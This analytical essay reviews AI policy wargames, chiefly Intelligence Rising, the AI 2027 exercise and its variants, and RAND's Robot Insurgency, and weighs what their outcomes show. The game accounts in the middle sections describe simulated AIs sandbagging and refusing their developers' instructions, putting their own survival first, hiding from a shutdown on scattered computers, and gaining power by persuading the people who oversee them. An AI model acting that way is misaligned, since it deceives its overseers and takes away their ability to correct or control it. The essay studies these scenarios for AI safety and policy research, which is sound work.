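One online game is recorded more fully because the facilitator and three of the five players wrote down what had happened and why. It is probably the remote session of February 2021 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list. Two people played the US government, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

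The US players wanted an international body that would speed up safety research and stop work on more capable AI. After about six game years, all four teams had signed a treaty. Under it, the US government would police Alphabet, the Chinese government would police Tencent, and safety research would be public. The treaty had no independent arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing continued their research.

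China had been secretly building up its cyber power since the first turn, and its lead nearly won it the game outright. To prevent this, a US player told Alphabet that the government would overlook research into cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step toward AGI. The player reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so if somebody was going to build it, Alphabet was the best candidate.

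China attacked Alphabet with cyber and conventional weapons. The Americans tried to submit to Chinese leadership to save the situation, but a dice roll ruled that out, so they backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI, which failed. The US then launched a nuclear strike, but China still won the game through its cyber power. China chose to develop comprehensive AI services, spent years validating safety procedures before full deployment, and rolled successfully for a safe system.

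Much of this fits the facilitators' general account, including the strong company breaking the treaty and the attack that followed. But the players' explanations change the meaning of some of these events. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the forbidden research secretly. As a beginner confused by the rules on secret actions, they did it openly, which provoked the attack. Someone watching the game from outside would think the company meant to break the treaty openly.

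China's behaviour also looks different from its player's point of view. The player had played before and asked for the role, expecting the others to be kind people who would care more about a safe ending than about winning. The player used talks about safe AI to gain concessions and to distract the Americans from the cyber build-up. When the treaty needed a quick redraft, the player left out a line that would have stopped China from hacking, and the American signed without noticing. The player attributed the omission to neglect. A facilitator tallying games could reasonably record this as one in which China took safety seriously and won, but that record wouldn't distinguish a government that cares about safety from one that finds the subject useful.

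China's years of validation seem to conflict with the finding that no team delayed. Perhaps the facilitators did not count them as a delay, because China had planned the testing from the start and wasn't reacting to a warning about a finished system. Either way, China waited after it had beaten its rivals, when it had almost nothing to lose by waiting. This supports the idea that players rushed more because of the race than because they were indifferent to the risk.

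The US player was disturbed by how easily the commitment to cooperation had given way. Afterwards the player thought a Chinese victory would have been better than everyone losing, and regretted not seeing this sooner. By the time Alphabet's plan became clear, the US had used both of its actions, and the player spent about two minutes unable to think of a response. The player also admitted wavering between playing a plausible American administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into the government. The player thought the rules were part of the problem, because either one team won or everyone lost, and wanted a version with a shared victory. One homemade variant, described in *agi development role playing game*, makes declaring a winner optional and adds a team for the AI alignment community, but the description doesn't include how its games ended.

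The facilitator called this the most interesting and entertaining game since play had moved online. That is a reason for some caution about the larger study, because people remember a game with a broken treaty and a nuclear strike better than an uneventful one.

### How Axios reported it

The facilitators' recollections show that people who already know competition can lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology tend to act out that danger when they play under rules that reward speed. Axios went too far when it covered the research in March 2025. Its opening sentence said the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" that competition will have this result.

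The Axios article quotes a line from the 2024 version of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper about firms emphasising safety to governments "but often deprioritizing it internally". The line describes students, researchers and think-tank staff who were pretending to run technology companies, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about real ones. The article does not mention the result about delaying deployment, or that the findings came from the designers' memories.

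The Axios article gave more space to American politics. Two months into the second Trump administration, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now." He was applying one of the study's weaker patterns to current events. Axios also reported that the developers found the board game's results more instructive than the online version's. The paper makes the smaller claim that in-person players were more engaged and more creative, but that this difference did not directly affect the stories that emerged.

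Gruetzemacher said he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. Playing with them would also help fill a gap in his evidence, since the people whose choices the game is meant to represent had hardly played it. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after each session and that the results will appear in later publications. Those results should be better evidence of how the game affects players than the facilitators' impression that it can greatly change their beliefs.

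## The AI 2027 exercise: set-up, the AI player and reported outcomes

In the AI 2027 exercise, unlike in Intelligence Rising, someone plays the AI, with a goal that the other players can't see. The exercise has also reached some of the Washington audience that Gruetzemacher hoped for. The AI Futures Project, which created it, lists congressional staffers among past participants, as well as journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

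### The scenario behind the exercise

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) went through its plot soon after it came out in a Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*.

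In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI agents that outperform the best programmers by early 2027 and have automated AI research by the middle of that year. The story splits after warning signs appear that the AIs may not have the goals their developers tried to give them. In one branch, the company applies a superficial fix and continues at the same pace. It ends up with misaligned systems smarter than its staff, and people realise this only after putting the systems in charge of everything. In the other branch, the company slows down a little, finds the underlying problem and fixes it, and a committee of executives and officials, including the president, ends up controlling the AIs. Both branches include a deal between the United States and China, though Kokotajlo said that the story could very easily have led to war instead.

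The project's follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues that the United States and China should agree to a temporary pause in frontier AI research, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

### Why the game starts in April 2027

The exercise begins in April 2027, partway through the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, defines as an AI as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. China is close behind and is running its own version after stealing the model weights.

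A superhuman coder matters because so much of AI research is programming. Researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results. When AI writes the code, they can try experiments that used to take too long to program, and they waste less computing power on runs spoiled by bugs. But the coder may not be good at choosing experiments or interpreting results, and it doesn't provide more computers, so people still have an important part in research at the start of the game. The next milestone, an AI that can do all of the research, comes only a few months later in the scenario.

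The organisers chose April 2027 because they think it is the last point at which their story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody has automated research engineering, and companies are unlikely to have good enough security to keep China out any time soon. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and they think the story could go in many directions.

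Starting late is a sensible use of four hours, because the organisers expect little to be decided in the earlier years. But it also means that players can't prevent the theft or negotiate a treaty before the race becomes desperate. They miss the early years when the more cooperative groups in Intelligence Rising built trust, so their games can't show whether acting earlier would have helped.

The date was uncertain from the start. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder was around early 2028. That median moved back to 2029 during 2025, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines and had thought them too fast. FutureSearch later found many of the scenario's predictions uncomfortably close to reality and began updating its own forecasts. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that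 in February 2026 the authors estimated progress had run at about two-thirds of the speed they had expected. A later date alone wouldn't invalidate the exercise, which only needs the same situation to arise eventually. But it would give governments and security teams more time to act first, and the exercise's starting point assumes they won't.

### Roles, rounds and rulings

The exercise works for 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, according to the organisers, though one participant remembered a game lasting more than six hours. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US president, China and the head of the leading AI company as examples of roles. Other sessions have included a White House chief of staff, rival AI companies, Europe, and one player representing everyone who works on AI safety. Lifland said in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that former government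 officials sometimes played the US government and that technical experts often played the AIs.

Each round lasts about half an hour and represents a few months. At most eight rounds fit into four hours, and probably fewer with the briefing and closing discussion. A game of six three-month rounds would run from April 2027 to October 2028.

These rounds are much shorter than the two-year turns of Intelligence Rising, so players can pause for a few months without giving up a large part of the game. A few months may still be a lot to lose, because the scenario moves from automated coding to automated research in that time. A company with a three-month lead might see a three-month pause as giving up the race.

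The pace of AI progress is fixed in advance and follows the scenario. The facilitator has to rule on everything else, often within minutes, including whether a cyberattack would destroy a data centre or whether Congress would accept the nationalisation of a company. One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies but felt limited because the game master had time only for quick rulings. The player had also tried a similar 90-minute game and thought it had taught them about as much.

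The project offers to run the exercise for groups or help them run it themselves, but it has been less open about the rules. One reader complained that its summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Without the rules, the exercise is hard to examine from outside. A critic of Intelligence Rising can point to the rule that rewards a team for rushing, but in the AI 2027 exercise a similar incentive might come from a ruling that nobody wrote down.

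### A player with a hidden goal

Before play begins, the person playing the AI determines its goals by rolling dice or drawing from a prepared distribution. In one session the distribution included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The AI player pursues these goals for the rest of the game, and the other players have to work out from the AI's behaviour whether they can trust it.

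In the AI 2027 exercise, the AI has a goal from the start. The AI player can hide it, and the other players can look for it, using alignment warnings as evidence about the AI player. In Intelligence Rising, players have nothing to detect before the safety check, because the system has no goal until the dice are rolled.

This evidence can be very weak. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the exercise, suppose that the players think the AI has an even chance of being aligned. An aligned AI passes a safety test 95% of the time. A misaligned AI wants to look trustworthy, so it passes 90% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is aligned becomes

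(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The players have learned almost nothing. If the AI fails the test, the chance that it is misaligned rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%, so there is still a one-in-three chance that they would be shutting down an aligned AI. Better tests would widen the gap between the two pass rates, but a careful AI player will try to narrow it.

China starts with a stolen copy of the American AI, so the two countries' systems should have the same goals until further training changes them. If one is misaligned, the other probably is too, and the two might find it easier to bargain with each other than with the people who run them. When weights are stolen, assuming shared goals is better than rolling for each system's safety independently, as Intelligence Rising does.

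The choice of distribution matters a great deal, because if most of the possible goals are misaligned, most games will feature a dangerous AI no matter how well people play. One participant thought the AI's values in their game, which combined loyalty to the developer's written specification with a short-sighted habit of cheating for good scores, were unrealistically optimistic. The organisers also change other parts of the set-up, and have run versions in which one government is unusually competent and worried about AI.

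### The organisers' summary of outcomes

The AI Futures Project reports that no two games are alike, but most end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In some games, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. Cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

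The summary gives no counts, so "sometimes" could mean three games or fifteen. It also doesn't specify whether the wars happened in the same games as the misaligned AIs.

Several of these outcomes also depend on the set-up. AI capabilities advance at the scenario's pace, so superintelligence arrives unless the players do something drastic to stop it. Whether the AI begins with good intentions depends on the draw. Every game has cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because the first thing players learn is that China has stolen the most valuable software in the world. The passive governments, the invasions and the wars are more informative because they depended mainly on the players and the facilitator.

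The summary also omits how often players received an alignment warning and what they did about it. The available evidence on both points is a few stories from participants.

### Steven Adler as a misaligned AI

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described joining about a dozen people for a session run by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Other players represented the president, his chief of staff and the AI safety world. Adler played the AI, which would become more capable every round, including at training still more powerful systems.

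Adler's first job was to roll dice to determine the AI's values. The dice reflect the organisers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so whether developers succeed depends on luck. In his session they were unlucky. His character wasn't evil, but if it ever had to choose between its own survival and what was right for humanity, it was supposed to choose survival.

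An AI with this goal has little reason to harm anyone while its interests and humanity's coincide. It could do excellent research, answer questions honestly and pass most tests, and its developers might conclude that it was aligned. The conflict begins when they want to shut it down, retrain it or replace it, which is what worried developers are most likely to try. A test would reveal the problem only if it threatened the AI's survival, and such a test might itself provoke the conflict.

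Adler acknowledged that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than any a real one could devise. He still valued the role because it showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. Most exercises about AI risk ask people to imagine themselves as defenders, who can easily overlook a weakness that an attacker would quickly notice.

The roll also leaves out the effect of players' safety research. In Intelligence Rising, this research can improve the players' odds, but in Adler's session the dice set the AI's first values before anyone had made a choice. Players could respond only afterwards, by investigating the AI, restraining it or training a better one.

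### AIs that refused to work

Adler's AI might also have had reason to worry about its own replacement. In another game, recounted on an online forum, all the AIs were misaligned, and they basically refused to begin the rapid self-improvement that leads to superintelligence because they didn't think they could control the systems they would create.

The misaligned AIs had the same problem as the humans. If nobody knows how to give a more capable system the right goals, an AI that builds its successor may create one that doesn't care about its builder's goals. Other people on the forum disagreed about whether real AIs would be so cautious.

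One commenter argued that competition would push AIs forward just as it pushes people. An AI that refuses to build its successor may expect a rival company's AI to build one anyway. It is also under pressure to believe convenient things, such as that current alignment techniques will probably work on the next system. Another replied that people race largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that a more capable AI would be better at resolving that uncertainty and coordinating with others.

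A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rival. Say the AI gets a value V if it builds a successor that keeps its goals, which happens with probability p, and nothing if the successor has other goals. If it refuses, it keeps its present position, worth S, unless somebody else builds a superintelligence first, which happens with probability q. The AI should build when

p × V > (1 − q) × S.

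Suppose, for illustration, that V is 1, S is 0.6 and p is 0.3. If there is no rival, q is 0 and the AI refuses to build, because building is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.6. If a rival has a 60% chance of succeeding, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the AI builds. A misaligned AI is therefore likely to be most reliably cautious when there is no race.

A third commenter suggested that alignment might be just beyond human ability but solvable by a slightly smarter AI. That AI would then have no reason to stop, and its successor would serve the AI's goals rather than humanity's. The reply was that an AI which stopped to solve alignment when its company had told it to work on capabilities would already have shown the kind of caution in question. That is true, but it should not reassure people much if the AI solves alignment only for itself.

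So refusal doesn't show whether an AI is aligned. In one game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever the Western players tried to get it to use its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. They were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to the world after AGI.

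The other players misjudged the AI's goals, but their alarm was reasonable, because a misaligned AI might also sandbag and give the same explanation. Even if they had believed the AI, they would still have faced a system that ignored its developers' instructions and decided for itself how fast humanity should move. Some people would call such a system aligned because it wants what is good for humanity. Others would say that an aligned AI must also accept correction, since nobody can check from outside whether its judgment is as good as it thinks.

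The disagreement was sharper in a third game, in which the Trump administration had taken over the American AI company. The AI refused to do any more work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. It was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the ongoing race, but not to help its own side move faster. According to a participant, the AI was aligned with its specification, which included the flourishing of humanity, but doubted that the new leadership was.

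This AI had roughly the goals its developers had written down, yet it used its importance to demand a say in who governed the company. A developer who wanted an AI that would resist a power grab might welcome this. A president would probably consider it mutiny, and would have some grounds for objecting to an unelected machine choosing its own supervisors. The specification in that game apparently allowed this behavior, so knowing that the AI was aligned was not enough to predict whom it would obey.

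It is hard to know how much of this would apply to a real model, because the person playing the AI had opinions about the Trump administration before the game started, and the AI's distrust may have been the player's own. A real model could have learned similar attitudes from its training, or it could have learned to obey whoever controls it. These games are better at showing that a specification can leave open whether an AI should obey than at predicting what a model would do.

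### Pulling the plug in Washington

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in Washington of an exercise based on AI 2027. The players included well-known AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that one participant called it the biggest warning they could have hoped for. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

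They still lost, because locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers in different places. In the closing discussion, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

These players took drastic action after an alignment warning, whereas no team in Intelligence Rising did so at the point of deployment. But these players had a much clearer warning, because they watched an AI rebel. They also had to act across borders after the AI could have spread, while a company that delays a launch only has to stop itself.

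The defeat is weaker evidence because the players didn't play out the AI's return to power, but agreed that it would probably happen. Whether it would happen depends largely on technical questions that a room of policy people can't settle by discussion, such as how well a very large model could run on a few ordinary computers and how quickly investigators could find it. The players may have been right, but people who already believed that an escaped superintelligence can't be stopped were likely to judge that they had lost.

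The participant thought that unplugging everything had also removed the AIs that might have fought the rogue one. The players had acted as if they had unlimited time to rebuild with systems they understood. If they had kept the other AIs running, those AIs might have defended them, but AIs with training similar to the rogue one's might have been misaligned too. To match the rogue AI's speed, people might also have had to give the defending AIs so much authority that those AIs could take over.

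One answer to this worry is the strategy-stealing assumption, associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If people have aligned AIs, those AIs can use any strategy that a misaligned AI could, so the outcome should depend mostly on which side has more resources. A single AI on a few hidden computers would then be in a poor position. The participant wasn't convinced, partly because the argument assumes that people have solved alignment, and the Washington players had just learned that it was unsolved.

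### The story and the game feed each other

The exercises came before the published scenario. Kokotajlo said in April 2025 that the team had run them basically for itself, to get ideas for the story, and that they became far more popular than anyone expected. The team also used advice from experts and comments from over a hundred readers. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the team didn't aim at a particular ending, and at least once it discarded a finished draft and started again. It wrote the bad ending first, then added a more hopeful branch that started from roughly the same premises.

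The game now starts from the AI 2027 scenario, which includes ideas from earlier players. The scenario sets the situation and the pace of progress, and it probably also supplies many of the new players' expectations. If a new group steals models, races and ends up with a misaligned superintelligence, that result does not independently confirm the forecast. The players may just be following a scenario that earlier groups helped to write, with a facilitator who knows how it goes.

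The circularity does little harm because the authors mostly describe the games as a source of ideas. It would be a serious problem if they presented the games as tests of the scenario. Games can make a story more varied, because players think of things that four or five authors would not. The surprises are therefore the more valuable results. A group of misaligned AIs that declined to build their successors doesn't fit either published ending, so it gives the authors something to explain.

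Sources differ on how many games were played. According to the scenario's main page, approximately 25 exercises informed it. The credits on the site's "About" page give "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, while the invitation to run the exercise on the same page gives over 30 iterations. Lifland said about 30 in the podcast. These numbers could all be true, since 25 is more than a dozen and some games may have been played too late to influence the text. With 8 to 14 players each, 25 games would have involved 200 to 350 people if nobody played twice, which fits "hundreds" better than a dozen games would.

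The project has also looked for a developer to build an online version, and aims eventually to have millions of people play it. Language models could take the other roles, so nobody would need to facilitate. The software could record every choice, which would let the organisers count how often players slow down after a warning. But a language model playing the president or the AI has probably been trained on a good deal of text about *AI 2027*, and it might steer the game towards that scenario.

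## AI Futures games with one government changed

Running the same game several times shows how much the result depends on the players. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, but nobody chose the differences between the groups, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Changing only one player's brief is closer to an experiment. It lets organisers test a more specific question, such as whether the ending changes if the American president understands the danger. They still need to run each version several times, because a difference between two versions means little until they know how much results vary between runs of the same version.

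The AI Futures Project already applies this reasoning to its written scenarios. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two "independent variables" from AI 2027. The leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it, and the misaligned AI fights its shutdown. The project kept the dates the same because changing too much at once "would muddy the analysis". Even so, it made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive. An author can list such changes, but nobody records the differences that new players bring to a tabletop game.

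The project has also run its tabletop exercise with one government changed. One participant has described two sessions, one in which the US government was unusually alarmed and competent and one in which the Chinese government was. Confidentiality rules kept the participant from revealing their role in the second session, which makes the account harder to interpret, since someone who played the AI would probably describe the session differently from someone who played China.

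### The Plan A game

In the Washington version, the American executive was much more worried about AI, and much more capable, than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

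The set-up resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The game shared the scenario's premise, which a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

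According to Astral Codex Ten, China would agree because its leaders have some of the same fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two countries wouldn't need to trust each other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the authors' estimate) and inspect each other's data centres. A facilitator who accepts these estimates will tend to let a pause hold, while one who doubts them will let somebody cheat, as usually happened in Intelligence Rising.

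The easy victory is little evidence about most of the plan. AI 2040 describes a gradual, controlled increase in AI capabilities through the 2030s, with pauses at key points, and warns that the deal could collapse if progress is too slow. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American and Russian nuclear treaties lasted decades but the Iran deal barely lasted two years. If the game followed the usual format, it covered about two years at most, so the players showed only that they could agree on a pause and keep it for a while. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and he and his coauthors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

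The team got ideas for AI 2027 from earlier exercises, but it didn't credit any in its announcement of AI 2040, and neither did Kokotajlo when he discussed the plan with Lawfare in August 2026. He said he hopes policymakers will go beyond written scenarios to war games, because a war game includes someone whose job is to break the plan. His example was a Japanese navy rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The team may well have learned something from the Plan A game, but it didn't claim in the announcement or the interview that the game shaped the text.

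### The Optimal China game

In the Beijing version, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government considered both American dominance through AI and the risk that AI would destroy humanity unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as the participants expected them to in real life. The person playing the AI drew goals that made it very power-seeking, subject to some ethical constraints. The AI also had the goal of following its written specification, and the players used OpenAI's published specification for this.

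Play began about nine months before superintelligence. The American companies tested their AI but missed the problem, because they mainly checked for outrageous actions that this AI would not have taken. The participant thought good tests for power-seeking or persuasion hardly exist, partly because realistic test environments are hard to build.

The participant came away thinking that AIs can in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, before they are superhuman at it. Past a certain level of ability, everyone who matters needs AI advisers, and the AIs can use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Persuasion can even make an obedient AI dangerous. It influences the people who write its specification, they rewrite the document to reflect the AI's values, and from then on it can pursue those values while following its instructions exactly. (The participant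 wasn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games.)

A power struggle also broke out inside an American AI company. The AI's specification put principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) second. Whoever physically controlled the computers could write the system prompt, so that control suddenly mattered. Copies of the AI with different prompts often came into conflict.

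At one point, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. The participant doesn't say who fired them or whether this happened before or after the power struggle. The strikes made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. For example, if the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added 5 a month, destroying 70 units would raise a month of Taiwan's output from 5% of the world's stock to about 17%. The participant thought Taiwan could also become more important without any missiles, if a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip. A commenter added that China may well take Taiwan and that people don't take this seriously enough.

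The players never achieved a pause, and the AIs won easily.

AI 2040 has proposals for some of these problems. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that new data centres should have kill switches that either government could use if the deal broke down. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Both arrangements are meant to get rid of the computers without a missile exchange, but they depend on a deal, which the alarmed Chinese government never got. The plan would also limit how persuasive AIs are allowed to be. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, concedes that the team hasn't settled exactly what such a rule would permit.

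### Why China had less to bargain with

The participant attributed the difference in endings to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, it can keep going and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose the race, so it should accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China is the side worried about a takeover, it can lead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power. Even then, it can have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the risk.

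A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the leader's beliefs matter so much. Count everything at stake as 1. Suppose a country would win the race with probability w, its leaders think the race will end in an AI takeover with probability r, and a deal would remove that risk. The country then gains from any deal that gives it a share larger than

w × (1 − r).

Let w be 0.9 for the United States and 0.1 for China, and let r be 0.5 for an alarmed government and 0.05 for an unworried one. In the Plan A game, the alarmed US government would need more than 0.45 and the unworried Chinese government more than 0.095, which leaves almost half of the total to bargain over. In Optimal China, the unworried US government would need more than 0.855 and the alarmed Chinese government more than 0.05. A deal is still possible, but China could get at most 0.145, which looks much like the American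 dominance that the Chinese team had ruled out. Alarm lowers the American minimum by 0.405 but the Chinese minimum by only 0.045.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the bargaining would be this easy, even between two governments that both fear uncontrolled AI. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and he thinks those concessions are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The Plan A game doesn't test his claim about Washington, because the organisers decided in advance that Washington would be wise. It did include a Chinese team that went along with the pause, but players in an afternoon's game give up much less by accepting second place than a real government would. The AI Futures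 Project lists how the Chinese leadership would view such a deal among its open questions.

### Was China too timid, and were there too few AIs?

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Another person involved in the game agreed that China's position was difficult, but wanted to try again to see whether China could win by pushing harder early for a deal. The participant answered that nine months didn't leave China much time.

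This disagreement matters because a timid player would make China's position look weaker than it is. In the calculation above, a bolder China would have to lower America's chance of winning the race to get a better deal. If a credible threat to American data centres cut that chance from 0.9 to 0.6, the unworried Americans would need only 0.57, and China could ask for up to 0.43. The threat might instead start a war, and the only way to find out is to play the game.

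Another objection was that a game with one to four AIs is far too narrow. The commenter who raised it expects future AIs to get many of their goals from their system prompts and surrounding software, with the company's specification acting mostly as a limit. Copies of one model would then be thousands or millions of separate agents with different goals.

The participant replied that computing power is very unevenly spread. In the game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt. They made up about 20% of the world's AIs at first and a bit more than 50% at one point. The five largest groups controlled something like 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The participant added that the public also had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game, which didn't change the outcome much but might have if there had been a pause.

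I find the reply convincing about who has power, less so about what the AIs want.

That second question matters more if every copy has the same hidden desire for power despite having different instructions. The copies in this game fought one another, but the AIs as a group still came out ahead of the humans.

### What two games can establish

Taken at face value, the two sessions suggest that the leading country can stop a race, but the trailing country can only ask it to. Kokotajlo's recent thinking goes further in the same direction. He told Lawfare that it was possibly a mistake for AI 2040 to have nothing very important happen until the deal with China. According to 80,000 Hours, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China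 too. Neither session tested this approach, since the Americans in the Plan A game led an international agreement from the start.

The comparison is also imperfect because the players were different, and the people playing the AIs differed in their goals and persuasive skill. The Chinese government in Optimal China wasn't an exact counterpart of the American one in the Plan A game, because it also refused to accept its rival's dominance. A China that cared only about survival might have accepted a poor deal and got the pause it wanted. The AIs sometimes win even when both governments behave normally, so one more AI victory doesn't show that an alarmed China makes no difference.

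Chance could easily have produced the same pair of results. If it made no difference which government was alarmed, and humans won half of all games, they would win the Plan A game and lose the Optimal China game one time in four. The chance that humans would win every Plan A game and lose every Optimal China game falls to 1 in 16 with two games of each version, and to 1 in 64 with three. Three of each would take six sessions, and the real results would probably be messier. It would help if the same groups played both versions, with half of them starting with Optimal China, so that what people learn in their first game doesn't always favour the same government.

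## RAND's games about an AI that may be out of control

Unlike the AI Futures Project's exercise, which starts while people still seem to be in charge of their AI, RAND's Robot Insurgency game starts after an AI is out of anyone's control and people have already died. The players have to decide how the US government should respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This definition suits RAND's scenario because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives, which the players never learn.

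### How a Day After game works

Ten to sixteen players play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The players then work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options presented as their staffs' work, and agree on what to recommend to the president.

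Smith and colleagues call this "light roleplay". Each player speaks for the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it in real life. The game takes two hours and needs no preparation. It has two turns, and the crisis changes in the second, usually for the worse. At the end the facilitator asks the players to judge their earlier advice with hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to find what somebody could have done to prevent it.

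RAND runs these games on a platform called Infinite Potential. By default, the games are set 12 to 18 months after the day of play, in a world where politics, technology and weaknesses in computer systems are about the same as today's. A player such as a former deputy secretary can therefore give advice without first learning about a fictional world.

The games take this form because Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that Washington probably won't handle them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to know what officials would need in one. RAND's staff listen for the questions players struggle to answer, the capabilities they wish they had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wish existed. Prevention is therefore a side topic, covered only by groups that have time to backcast.

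### One government and a fixed script

Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. If the committee recommends sending ships toward Taiwan, no opposing player responds, and the committee moves on to a second turn that the scenario's writers prepared in advance. A Day After game is hardly a wargame by NATO's test, which requires players to face the results of their decisions. It is closer to the talk-through that CISA describes, although RAND calls these events both "exercises" and "games".

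The game's writers can still make the scenario harder for the players. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. However well the officials handled FlowGPT, the second turn introduced an equally capable competitor with few safety constraints and weights that anyone could download. The officials had some leverage over FlowGPT but none over its competitor, so they needed a new plan.

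Without consequences, players also don't have to make trade-offs. In Intelligence Rising, a government that uses an action on a treaty can't use it on something else. A Day After committee can ask for everything, and the Robot Insurgency players more or less did. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that came up. A few emerged as priorities, but the players didn't have to give up one to get another.

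Rich Girven of RAND describes the platform as a feedback channel, an idea he borrows from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by responding to the results of their own actions. The comparison works for policymakers, who can learn from the games what they are missing, but the players get very little feedback because their advice is never tested in the real world.

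In exchange, RAND gets players who probably wouldn't give up several days for a wargame. It also wanted a game short enough to repeat with many groups, since it is hard to know in advance whose experience will be useful in an AGI crisis.

### What the players learn, and when

Robot Insurgency, which RAND first ran in spring 2025, is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A massive cyberattack has hit American "cyber-physical systems" (computer-controlled machines and equipment), including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the country, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss the likely culprit, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack.

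When the committee meets again one game week later, it knows that the attackers were autonomous AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act independently, for example by taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

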